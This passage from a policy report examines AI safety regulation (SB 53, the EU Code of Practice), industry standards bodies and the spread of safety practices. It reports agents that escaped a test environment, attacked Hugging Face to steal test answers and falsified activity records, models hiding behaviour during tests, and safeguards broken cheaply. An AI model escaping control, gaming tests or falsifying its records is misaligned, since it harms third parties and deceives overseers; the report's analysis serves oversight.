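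A developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or require a list of changes, so a company could justify a revision in general terms and leave out many of the specific changes, as Zhu found companies doing. A company can also weaken a promise as long as it gives a reason.

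A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework. The law also requires companies to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and it protects safety staff who report serious dangers.

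The final law was weaker than its supporters had wanted. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

The laws in New York and Illinois, like California's, are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. New York still set a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, giving developers 72 hours instead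 of California's 15 days.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Independent experts, with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, wrote a Code of Practice to show developers how to comply. They finished it in July 2025, about ten months after they started and two months late. They were still much faster than CEN and CENELEC, and this speed supports Roberts and Ziosi's view of who should handle new questions.

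The Code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. A developer that signs it promises to write a framework and to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the developer must decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it set in advance, and report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

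| | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Which models count** | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| **Who sees the framework** | The public, apart from redactions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if this helps to reduce risk |
| **What happens after a change** | The company publishes the new version and a justification | The company gives the AI Office the new version and a log of how and why it changed |
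| **Outside testing** | The company describes its approach | The company uses independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code requires more than SB 53, but less of the result is public. Mistral AI, for example, signed the Code but was still among the companies on METR's list that had published no framework. It may have given one to the AI Office privately.

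Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It has had its full powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will use them.

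### What companies changed

Most companies covered by the laws already had frameworks. The twelve frameworks that METR and SaferAI compared were all published before California passed SB 53 or the EU finished its Code, so it is hard to find a frontier developer that published its first framework only because a law required it.

The laws probably affected some revisions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code made it one of the four required risks. SB 53's list of ten subjects may explain some of the commitments Meta added in April 2026. Both companies could have made these changes without a law, so the timing is only weak evidence of the laws' influence.

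Other changes suggest that companies treat the law as a minimum and keep more ambitious promises separate. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This lets a company promise more in the voluntary document without making every promise legally binding. Microsoft has moved to yearly reviews of its framework, which matches the minimum in SB 53.

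Formal standards and laws have most clearly improved reporting on new models. In 2025, Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card weeks after the model's release and faced only criticism. Today, a large developer that published its risk summary for a new frontier model that late would be breaking California law.

### The first tests of SB 53

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required, which Fortune (2026) described as a possible breach of SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods,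 but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Vague wording can protect a company from enforcement when the company writes the rule itself.

In a more serious case in July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, and some falsified records of their own activity, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

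The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Most types of incident count only if somebody is hurt or the damage is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in losses. The exception, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, seems to fit the falsified records better, but the deception must also materially increase the risk of catastrophe. An event that causes no harm can therefore fall outside the law even if it is a useful warning.

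The public learned the details from OpenAI and from researchers at METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. The researchers, to whom OpenAI had given access, could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could set these limits because SB 53 requires no independent audit. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee holding the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

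When California sued OpenAI over the attack, it relied on older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

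The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If that is accurate, even an authority with legal powers can struggle to find out what happened inside a developer.

Four advocacy groups had already prepared a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on unfair competition law, perhaps because private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53. No court has ruled on either case. If the state wins partly because of OpenAI's public statements, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also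 a reason to make fewer.

### A higher floor, with gaps

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a flexible law whose requirements companies could fill in as they established best practices. A year later *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report that Ziosi helped write, defended this approach on the grounds that acting too early risks entrenching bad rules, while waiting risks leaving people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while the state collects evidence for later laws. AEI likewise considers required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

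That defence depends on the state getting the evidence. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents and to strengthen the system for evaluating models. The Hugging Face attack exposed both weaknesses, because the company had no duty to report it and decided what outsiders could examine.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law is hard to update. A state department will recommend new definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. ARI wants a federal agency with the power to start formal standard-setting, identify the best practices companies have developed and make them compulsory. This would give formal standards the legal force they now lack, though the agency would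 face the delays that Europe has had.

SB 53 has raised the minimum that large developers must disclose. They now risk a penalty if they skip their risk summaries, drop their frameworks or knowingly misstate how they follow them. They can still strengthen or weaken the frameworks themselves. The law has also locked in two weaknesses, a high threshold for reporting incidents and the lack of required audits. New York's shorter reporting deadline shows that legislators can improve the model as they copy it, but a shorter deadline helps only with events that the law counts as incidents.

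## Can AI companies set safety standards for themselves?

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer that writes it. Developers could agree on some of that content, and in autumn 2026 the largest American ones made several attempts at shared rules. The table compares these attempts with an older industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

| | Companies | What they do, promise or plan | Penalty for a breach |
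|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum (July 2023)** | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | Share research, best practices and warnings | None published |
| **Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned)** | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Not yet set out |
| **Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026)** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
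| **Dumfries House Principles (December 2026)** | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ten general principles | Unclear |

The Frontier Model Forum has mostly produced advice, including briefs on how to test for dangerous abilities and what a frontier safety framework should contain. Its founders and several philanthropists also set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about security flaws, threats and worrying abilities in their models. Each member has a selfish reason to take part, since it may hear of an attack before facing it. Outsiders can't tell how much the members share, because the exchanges are confidential.

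### The planned Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful organisation in July 2026. It would test the most capable models before release, and industry would provide most of its money so that it could afford top researchers and enough computing power. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

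Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

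According to a Chinese summary of the plan, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the Authority would turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into working standards and decide who is qualified to audit a model or a developer. The planners were still discussing whether it should test models itself, as the government's CAISI does. These accounts rely on unnamed people, and the plan may have changed since.

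### Where FINRA gets its power

The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees American brokers. FINRA writes rules, sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The firms pay for most of this through fees.

FINRA is powerful because federal law makes it hard to avoid. Under the Securities Exchange Act, almost every broker that deals with the public must belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for general securities firms. A firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court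 thought a private organisation probably could not lawfully use such power without government supervision.

No law would make AI developers join the Standards Authority, so a company that disliked its rules could leave and keep selling models. Large customers or insurers could put some pressure on it by requiring membership, much as Visa and Mastercard made online merchants adopt HTTPS. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, and that its design would determine how well it worked. Two months later, the companies were planning to do without the legal backing that FINRA depends on.

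### Promises at the White House and Buckingham Palace

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He then drafted a different agreement. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that it grew out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and that six companies signed it at the White House the following week, on 29 September. Trump published the one-page text as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the name used in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

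Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes its four parts:

- Internal controls should track what a model can do in sensitive fields such as biology, and stop it from launching cyberattacks.
- A dedicated team should run those controls.
- An outside auditor should check that they work.
- An independent committee of the company's board should read the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

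The companies already did several of these things. The auditor could be the most important addition, because California's legislators had dropped mandatory audits from SB 53.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

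The original text had no dates either, but on 3 December the White House published a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should have a safety team, an outside auditor and a published schedule for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim for its board committee to have met.

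LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding, while Stan calls the pledges voluntary. Nobody has announced what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, so in practice the difference is small. The timetable also sets no date for the auditors to finish. And since the standards are internal, six auditors could check six companies against six different lists. A common standards body could prevent that, so the Authority and the accord are more useful together than either would be alone.

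The Dumfries House Principles are much more general. King Charles invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland in the autumn, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the text. LaCasse reports that the signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. The principles also cover fairness, prudence, human dignity and the environment.

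*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) distinguishes standards from principles of this kind, which give a developer little idea of what to do. An auditor could check whether a company had tested a model for a particular ability, but would need a much more detailed rule to check whether the company had been prudent.

### Who chooses the people in charge

A standards body's rules for filling its top posts affect whose problems it takes seriously. Bucknall and colleagues show that the IETF and the Agentic AI Foundation, the consortium that looks after the Model Context Protocol, fill theirs in very different ways.

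| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can take part** | Anyone; there is no membership | Anyone can contribute to its projects, but members pay fees according to their tier |
| **Who chooses the leaders** | A committee of ten people, drawn at random from active participants who volunteer | Each top-tier member appoints one person to the board; the next tier shares one seat |
| **How participants can remove a leader** | Twenty of them can petition for a recall committee, which can remove the leader by a three-quarters vote | They can't |

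Volunteers for the IETF committee that appoints its leaders need a record of participation, such as attending three of the last five meetings. A company can encourage many employees to volunteer, but it can't be sure that any will be drawn, and no more than two of the ten members may have the same employer. The committee serves for a year, and most of the leaders it appoints serve two-year terms.

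The Agentic AI Foundation allows only eight top-tier members, so no other company can buy a place alongside Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The lowest two tiers have no board seats. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI donated the original projects, and each can veto changes to the charter during the foundation's first three years. The Model Context Protocol has two lead maintainers, who hold their posts for life, and only they may propose changes to how the project is run.

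Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing these powers, and they accept that a small group might be better at putting security first. Supporters can also argue that unhappy developers are free to copy the code and start a rival, though most of the companies that could support one already back the protocol. They can argue, too, that a fast-growing project needs stable leadership. But growth alone does not require such tight control, since two similar foundations, for PyTorch software and for cloud computing, give smaller members more seats and do not cap the top tier.

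FINRA's by-laws deal with the problem differently, by requiring more board members from outside the industry than from within it. The Standards Authority's founders could copy this rule even without legal backing.

### A proposed limit and a rival's reply

Companies can also develop a standard in public without going through any organisation. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

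Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four pieces of a passage. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on predictive ability would set a minimum perplexity.

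The measure is easy to calculate and needs no human graders. It also tends to improve steadily as developers train larger models on more text, so a limit on it could slow that scaling. But it is harder to relate to human ability. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted text better than people did, although it was far less capable than a person in most other ways.

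Anthropic replied within four days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Such training can make a model much better at programming, for example, without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer at the limit could keep making its models more capable while their perplexity stayed the same.

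This exchange had some of the IETF's virtues. OpenAI made a definite proposal, and Anthropic tried the measure on its own models before explaining what was wrong with it. At the IETF, though, a working group's chair would have to decide whether anyone had answered Kaplan's objections, and OpenAI could appeal the decision. The two companies have no chair and no way to settle the matter if they continue to disagree, and other developers don't have to respond.

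Each company may also prefer a measure that suits its own methods. Publishing figures helps, because other researchers can then judge Kaplan's technical points without trusting Anthropic's motives.

### Expertise and speed

Mueller and Yoo make a general case for private standards in AI, comparing them with regulation as it works in practice rather than with ideal regulation. They argue that the people closest to a technology know the most about it and can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. Several standards can compete, so companies learn which works best, and a successful standard can spread to other countries without a treaty.

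Recent events partly support the argument about speed. The White House accord took about a week, while Europe's formal standards for high-risk AI are still unfinished after more than three years. But the accord was quick largely because it left open the difficult questions of how to test a model, how much risk is acceptable and what an auditor should look for.

Mueller and Yoo also want self-regulation to happen through open processes that include many groups besides the companies, with some support from government. Their argument wouldn't apply to a body that three competitors plan among themselves unless that body included many other groups.

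### Capture

Companies that write their own rules may write them to suit themselves. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this danger but think careful design can manage it. FINRA's outside board members, for example, are meant to guard against it.

Companies can defeat a well-meant standards process by packing the vote. In the United States in 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving a plastic rival. They won by four votes. The association had an open process and members from many backgrounds, but it decided by majority vote, which rough consensus is supposed to avoid.

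AI developers have an extra advantage because they hold much of the evidence about their own models. Even a board of outsiders would depend on the developers for information unless it had the right to inspect them.

### Small and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the worry is reasonable because expensive tests and audits are a much heavier burden for a company with little revenue.

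A standard could exempt small developers, as SB 53 does from its requirement to publish a safety framework. That exemption would be harder to justify if a small developer built a dangerous model. A standard could instead apply to any model above a certain level of ability, and the industry could share the cost of testing.

Developers who publish their models' weights can't monitor everyone who downloads a model or take it back after an accident, so a rule that required either would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Standards could focus on tests before release, which these developers can run as well as anyone. Some models may still be too dangerous to release openly, but the companies planning the Authority sell closed models and would profit from that conclusion.

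### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Sharing advice on testing is unlikely to cause much legal trouble, but an agreement to hold back more capable models, as OpenAI proposes, looks more like a promise to limit what the companies sell.

Supporters can reply that courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. A 2004 US law also limits the damages a standards organisation can face, but it covers only organisations with open and balanced procedures and does not protect the companies that take part.

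Government supervision can give stronger protection against antitrust suits, as two Supreme Court cases involving the New York Stock Exchange show. In 1963 the court let a securities dealer sue the exchange for cutting off his telephone links to its members, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 it held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC did supervise those. If the three companies went ahead without federal oversight, they would avoid a political obstacle but could lose this defence against antitrust claims.

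### Companies that stay out

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. Meta and xAI signed but are not reported to be part of the Standards Authority, and no Chinese developer has joined either. A voluntary standard may still be worthwhile if it covers the companies with the most capable models, and others may join later, as Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum. But several frameworks have clauses on rivals, so one absent developer could weaken the standard for the others.

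Reactions to the accord differ partly over whether starting with a voluntary agreement makes later laws more or less likely. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though it leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race would reduce the risks.

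Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and companies that already pay for audits may come to support a law that requires them. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation and cited the companies' "tremendous self-policing", so the accord may also give politicians a reason to put off legislation.

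## Does the internet's experience explain which AI safety practices spread?

The internet cases give some idea of what to expect from voluntary promises like the White House accord. They suggest five predictions about AI safety practices:

- A practice spreads when the organisation that pays for it also benefits, as companies did when they used SSH to protect their own computers.
- Free, working software speeds it up, as with TCP/IP and Let's Encrypt.
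- It spreads more easily if one organisation can adopt it alone and benefit immediately, as with JSON.
- It spreads further if outsiders can see who has adopted it, as with browser tests.
- Restraint that costs a company money and mainly helps others spreads only with enforcement, as Do Not Track and robots.txt suggest.

These predictions fit AI developers fairly well, although the evidence is thin and the last prediction is too strong. But most safety practices lack the network effects that helped internet protocols spread, so a good start is less likely to lead to general adoption.

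### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

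The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Watermarking and provenance** | 92% |
| **Public reporting** | 64% |
| **Research on risks to society** | 55% |
| **Sharing information about risks** | 53% |
| **Having people try to provoke harmful behavior** | 35% |
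| **Work on society's greatest challenges** | 35% |
| **Rewards for outsiders who report flaws** | 34% |
| **Protecting model weights** | 17% or 23% |

A watermark is a signal hidden in a picture or recording, and a provenance record describes how somebody made the file. The 92% average is inflated because half of the companies had no audio or image models and automatically got full scores. The other eight averaged about 84%, which was still the best result. Six of them sat on the steering committee of the consortium behind a common format for provenance records, so they had a shared tool they had helped design. However, Bengio and colleagues write that people can remove or forge the marks with fairly simple edits, so adoption doesn't mean that they work well.

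The score for protecting weights has two values because the paper gives Palantir, a data analysis company, zero in one place and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

The most useful comparison is between two kinds of public reporting. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only about a third had reported safety evaluations. All of them had promised both in the same document, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. Private benefit probably explains it, although safety evaluations also cost more to produce than product descriptions.

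The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well and says nothing about it gets zero, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and other companies 41%, but this doesn't show that membership helped. The members include the largest developers, and companies that already did more may have been keener to join.

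### Nine practices compared

The table rates nine practices on the factors in the predictions. The ratings are judgements. The last column relies mainly on Wang and colleagues for 2024 and, for 2026, on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine leading developers.

| Practice | Private benefit | Cost | Available tools | Visible from outside? | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
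| **Training on human feedback** | High | Moderate | Published methods, code and data | Yes, in the model's answers | Standard at leading developers |
| **Model and system cards** | Moderate | Low | Templates | Yes | Usual at leading developers, but contents vary |
| **Watermarking and provenance** | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | A shared format | Partly | Seven of the eight companies with audio or image models, 2024 |
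| **Tests for dangerous abilities** | Moderate | Moderate to high | Inspect and public benchmarks | Reports are; their quality is hard to judge | Leading developers; little elsewhere |
| **Frontier safety frameworks** | Moderate | Low to write, high to follow | Rivals' frameworks | The text is; compliance mostly isn't | Five of nine, 2026 |
| **Rewards for reporting flaws** | Moderate | Low | Existing schemes for ordinary software | Yes | Half of 16 companies scored zero, 2024 |
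| **Strong protection of model weights** | High against ordinary theft | High | Few that are enough alone | Hardly | Unknown |
| **Independent review of safety tests** | Low | Moderate | Few | If published | Almost none of nine, 2026 |
| **Promises to pause** | Very low | Potentially very high | None needed | The promise is | Four companies had weakened theirs by 2026 |

The table leaves out whether a developer can adopt a practice alone, because developers can start almost any of these practices without waiting for others. Pausing is the main exception, since a developer that pauses loses much more if its rivals carry on.

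The practices at the top of the table differ from those at the bottom more in how much they benefit the developer than in how much they cost. For example, a policy for employees who report wrongdoing takes little money or effort to write and publish, but the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. None of the nine developers had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model under review helps people cause harm. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a bad result could delay a product.

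*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) offers a possible reason why visible benefit matters. It simulates 1,000 firms that could adopt a digital technology with ten times the usual average return. When firms counted adopters among all their neighbours, adoption stayed at about 1%. When they looked only at neighbours doing better than they were, adoption took off in almost every run. Training on human feedback fits this pattern, because everyone could see ChatGPT succeed. A safety practice that doesn't make a company visibly more successful would not spread this way. The simulation illustrates a mechanism but can't forecast what AI companies will do, and few safety practices offer returns anywhere near that large.

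Two practices fit the predictions badly. One is offering rewards for reporting flaws, which is cheap, visible and useful to the company, so it should be more common than it is. Wang and colleagues were also surprised by this, and cite earlier research suggesting that company policies discourage outside testers, who may fear legal action.

Protecting weights is the other puzzle, since weights are a very expensive asset for a company to lose. Companies may be protecting them well in secret. But a company has reason to spend only as much as the theft would cost it, and theft could harm everyone else far more. Companies acting in their own interest could therefore protect weights reasonably well against ordinary criminals but too little against a foreign intelligence service.

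Promises to pause fit the prediction about costly restraint. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened theirs, in some cases citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises open models, even though customers can add their own safety controls to them. These objections cast more doubt on the index's grades than on the claim about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

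Still, companies sometimes restrain themselves against their commercial interest without enforcement. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and later released a successor with safeguards to the public. Avoiding blame for a disaster can also be a private benefit. We should therefore expect such restraint to be rare and fragile without enforcement, but still possible.

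Nine practices at a small number of companies can't show which factor makes a practice spread. Anyone who rates the practices already knows how far they have spread, which may influence the ratings. Visible practices are also easier to count, so visibility may raise measured adoption more than real adoption. The causes overlap too. Human feedback had commercial value, published methods and researchers who changed employers, while frameworks had rivals' examples, an international summit and later the law. Better evidence would come from cases where only one factor changed, as when California enforced a privacy signal almost identical to Do Not Track, but AI has few such cases so far.

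### Adoption without a network effect

Most safety practices do not become more valuable to a company when its rivals adopt them. In the five-firm example based on Ozment and Schechter's model, with costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, all five firms adopted when the private benefit b was 2 and the network effect s was 10. If s is 0, each firm gets a benefit of 2 whatever the others do, so only the firm with a cost of 1 adopts.

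In the model, the extra benefit goes only to adopters, just as only someone with a fax machine can receive faxes. But when a developer stops its AI from helping with a weapon, everyone is safer, including rivals that did nothing, so those rivals gain no new reason to copy it. Suppose each adoption spares the public a harm worth 10. Adoption would then be worthwhile for society even at the firm with a cost of 9, but four of the five firms would still not adopt.

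The next table shows what some common measures achieve when b starts at 2 and s is 0.

| Measure | Firms that adopt |
|---|---|
| **None** | 1 |
| **A free tool halves every cost** | 2 |
| **Customers' demands raise b to 6** | 3 |
| **An enforced law covers only the two firms with the lowest costs** | 2 |
| **An enforced law covers all five** | 5 |

Each measure affects only the firms it reaches directly, so a law that covers some AI developers has no effect on the others. With an internet protocol, an order to a few organisations can lead many more to adopt it.

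For safety practices, s is probably low but not zero. Results are easier to compare if several developers run the same test, and a missing system card is more embarrassing once rivals publish theirs. But a weak network effect may lead only some firms to adopt a practice. For example, when b is 2 and s is 8, three of the five firms adopt.

### Other differences between protocols and safety practices

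Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who has long taken part in running the internet, doubts that it is a good model for governing AI. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he points out that a domain name must lead to the same place for everyone, so people had a strong reason to want a single internet. Hardly anyone wants a single AI, and many governments want their own. But Mok also thinks people can learn from an imperfect analogy. The comparison works best for the parts of AI that do need common formats, such as the connections between agents and outside tools.

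**Testing.** A browser test has a known right answer, such as a smiling face drawn correctly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) explains that safety is harder to test because researchers have to show that a model will not fail, even in situations they haven't thought of, and the model may hide bad behavior during the test. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie says AI researchers lack the accident records and clearly defined failures needed to make such a number meaningful. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. This is weak evidence, since one person coded only ten papers, but it suggests that such checks are not routine.

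Some parts of safety are already testable. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports trying to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. Two models' safeguards held, and FAR.AI broke those of the other two for less than $300 each. It also published a minimum standard of defences that developers already use. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another common test, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Tests like these could put pressure on companies that lag behind, much as public tests did with browser makers. They do not show whether a model would sabotage its developer when its inputs suggested that nobody was watching.

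Anyone could read the internet's specifications, but AI developers keep much of their safety work private. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full description of a company's defences would help a thief. But Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on protecting weights, so other companies could probably disclose more without much danger.

Millions of site owners had to adopt HTTPS, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A small group can agree more easily, as the four main browser makers have, but it is also more serious when one member doesn't adopt a safety practice. A careless AI developer could also endanger people who have never used its products, whereas a website without HTTPS mainly endangers its own visitors.

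Thaler and Aboba would wait five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure, and the first frontier safety framework is barely three years old, so weak adoption today may only mean that it is early. AI practices can also spread quickly, as when twelve companies published frameworks within 17 months. But models change faster than protocols, so a practice that takes ten years to spread may come too late for the models it was meant to control.

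**Irreversible failure.** Internet engineers could often fix a mistake after attackers found it. The first version of SSH and the first encryption for Wi-Fi both had security flaws, but both technologies succeeded because engineers could replace the weak parts. Many AI failures are recoverable too, and developers can learn from an incident like the attack on Hugging Face before a worse one happens. But for failures that nobody could undo, the internet's habit of deploying first and repairing later is a poor guide, and the case for enforcing safety practices before an accident is much stronger.

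### How copying can spread laxity

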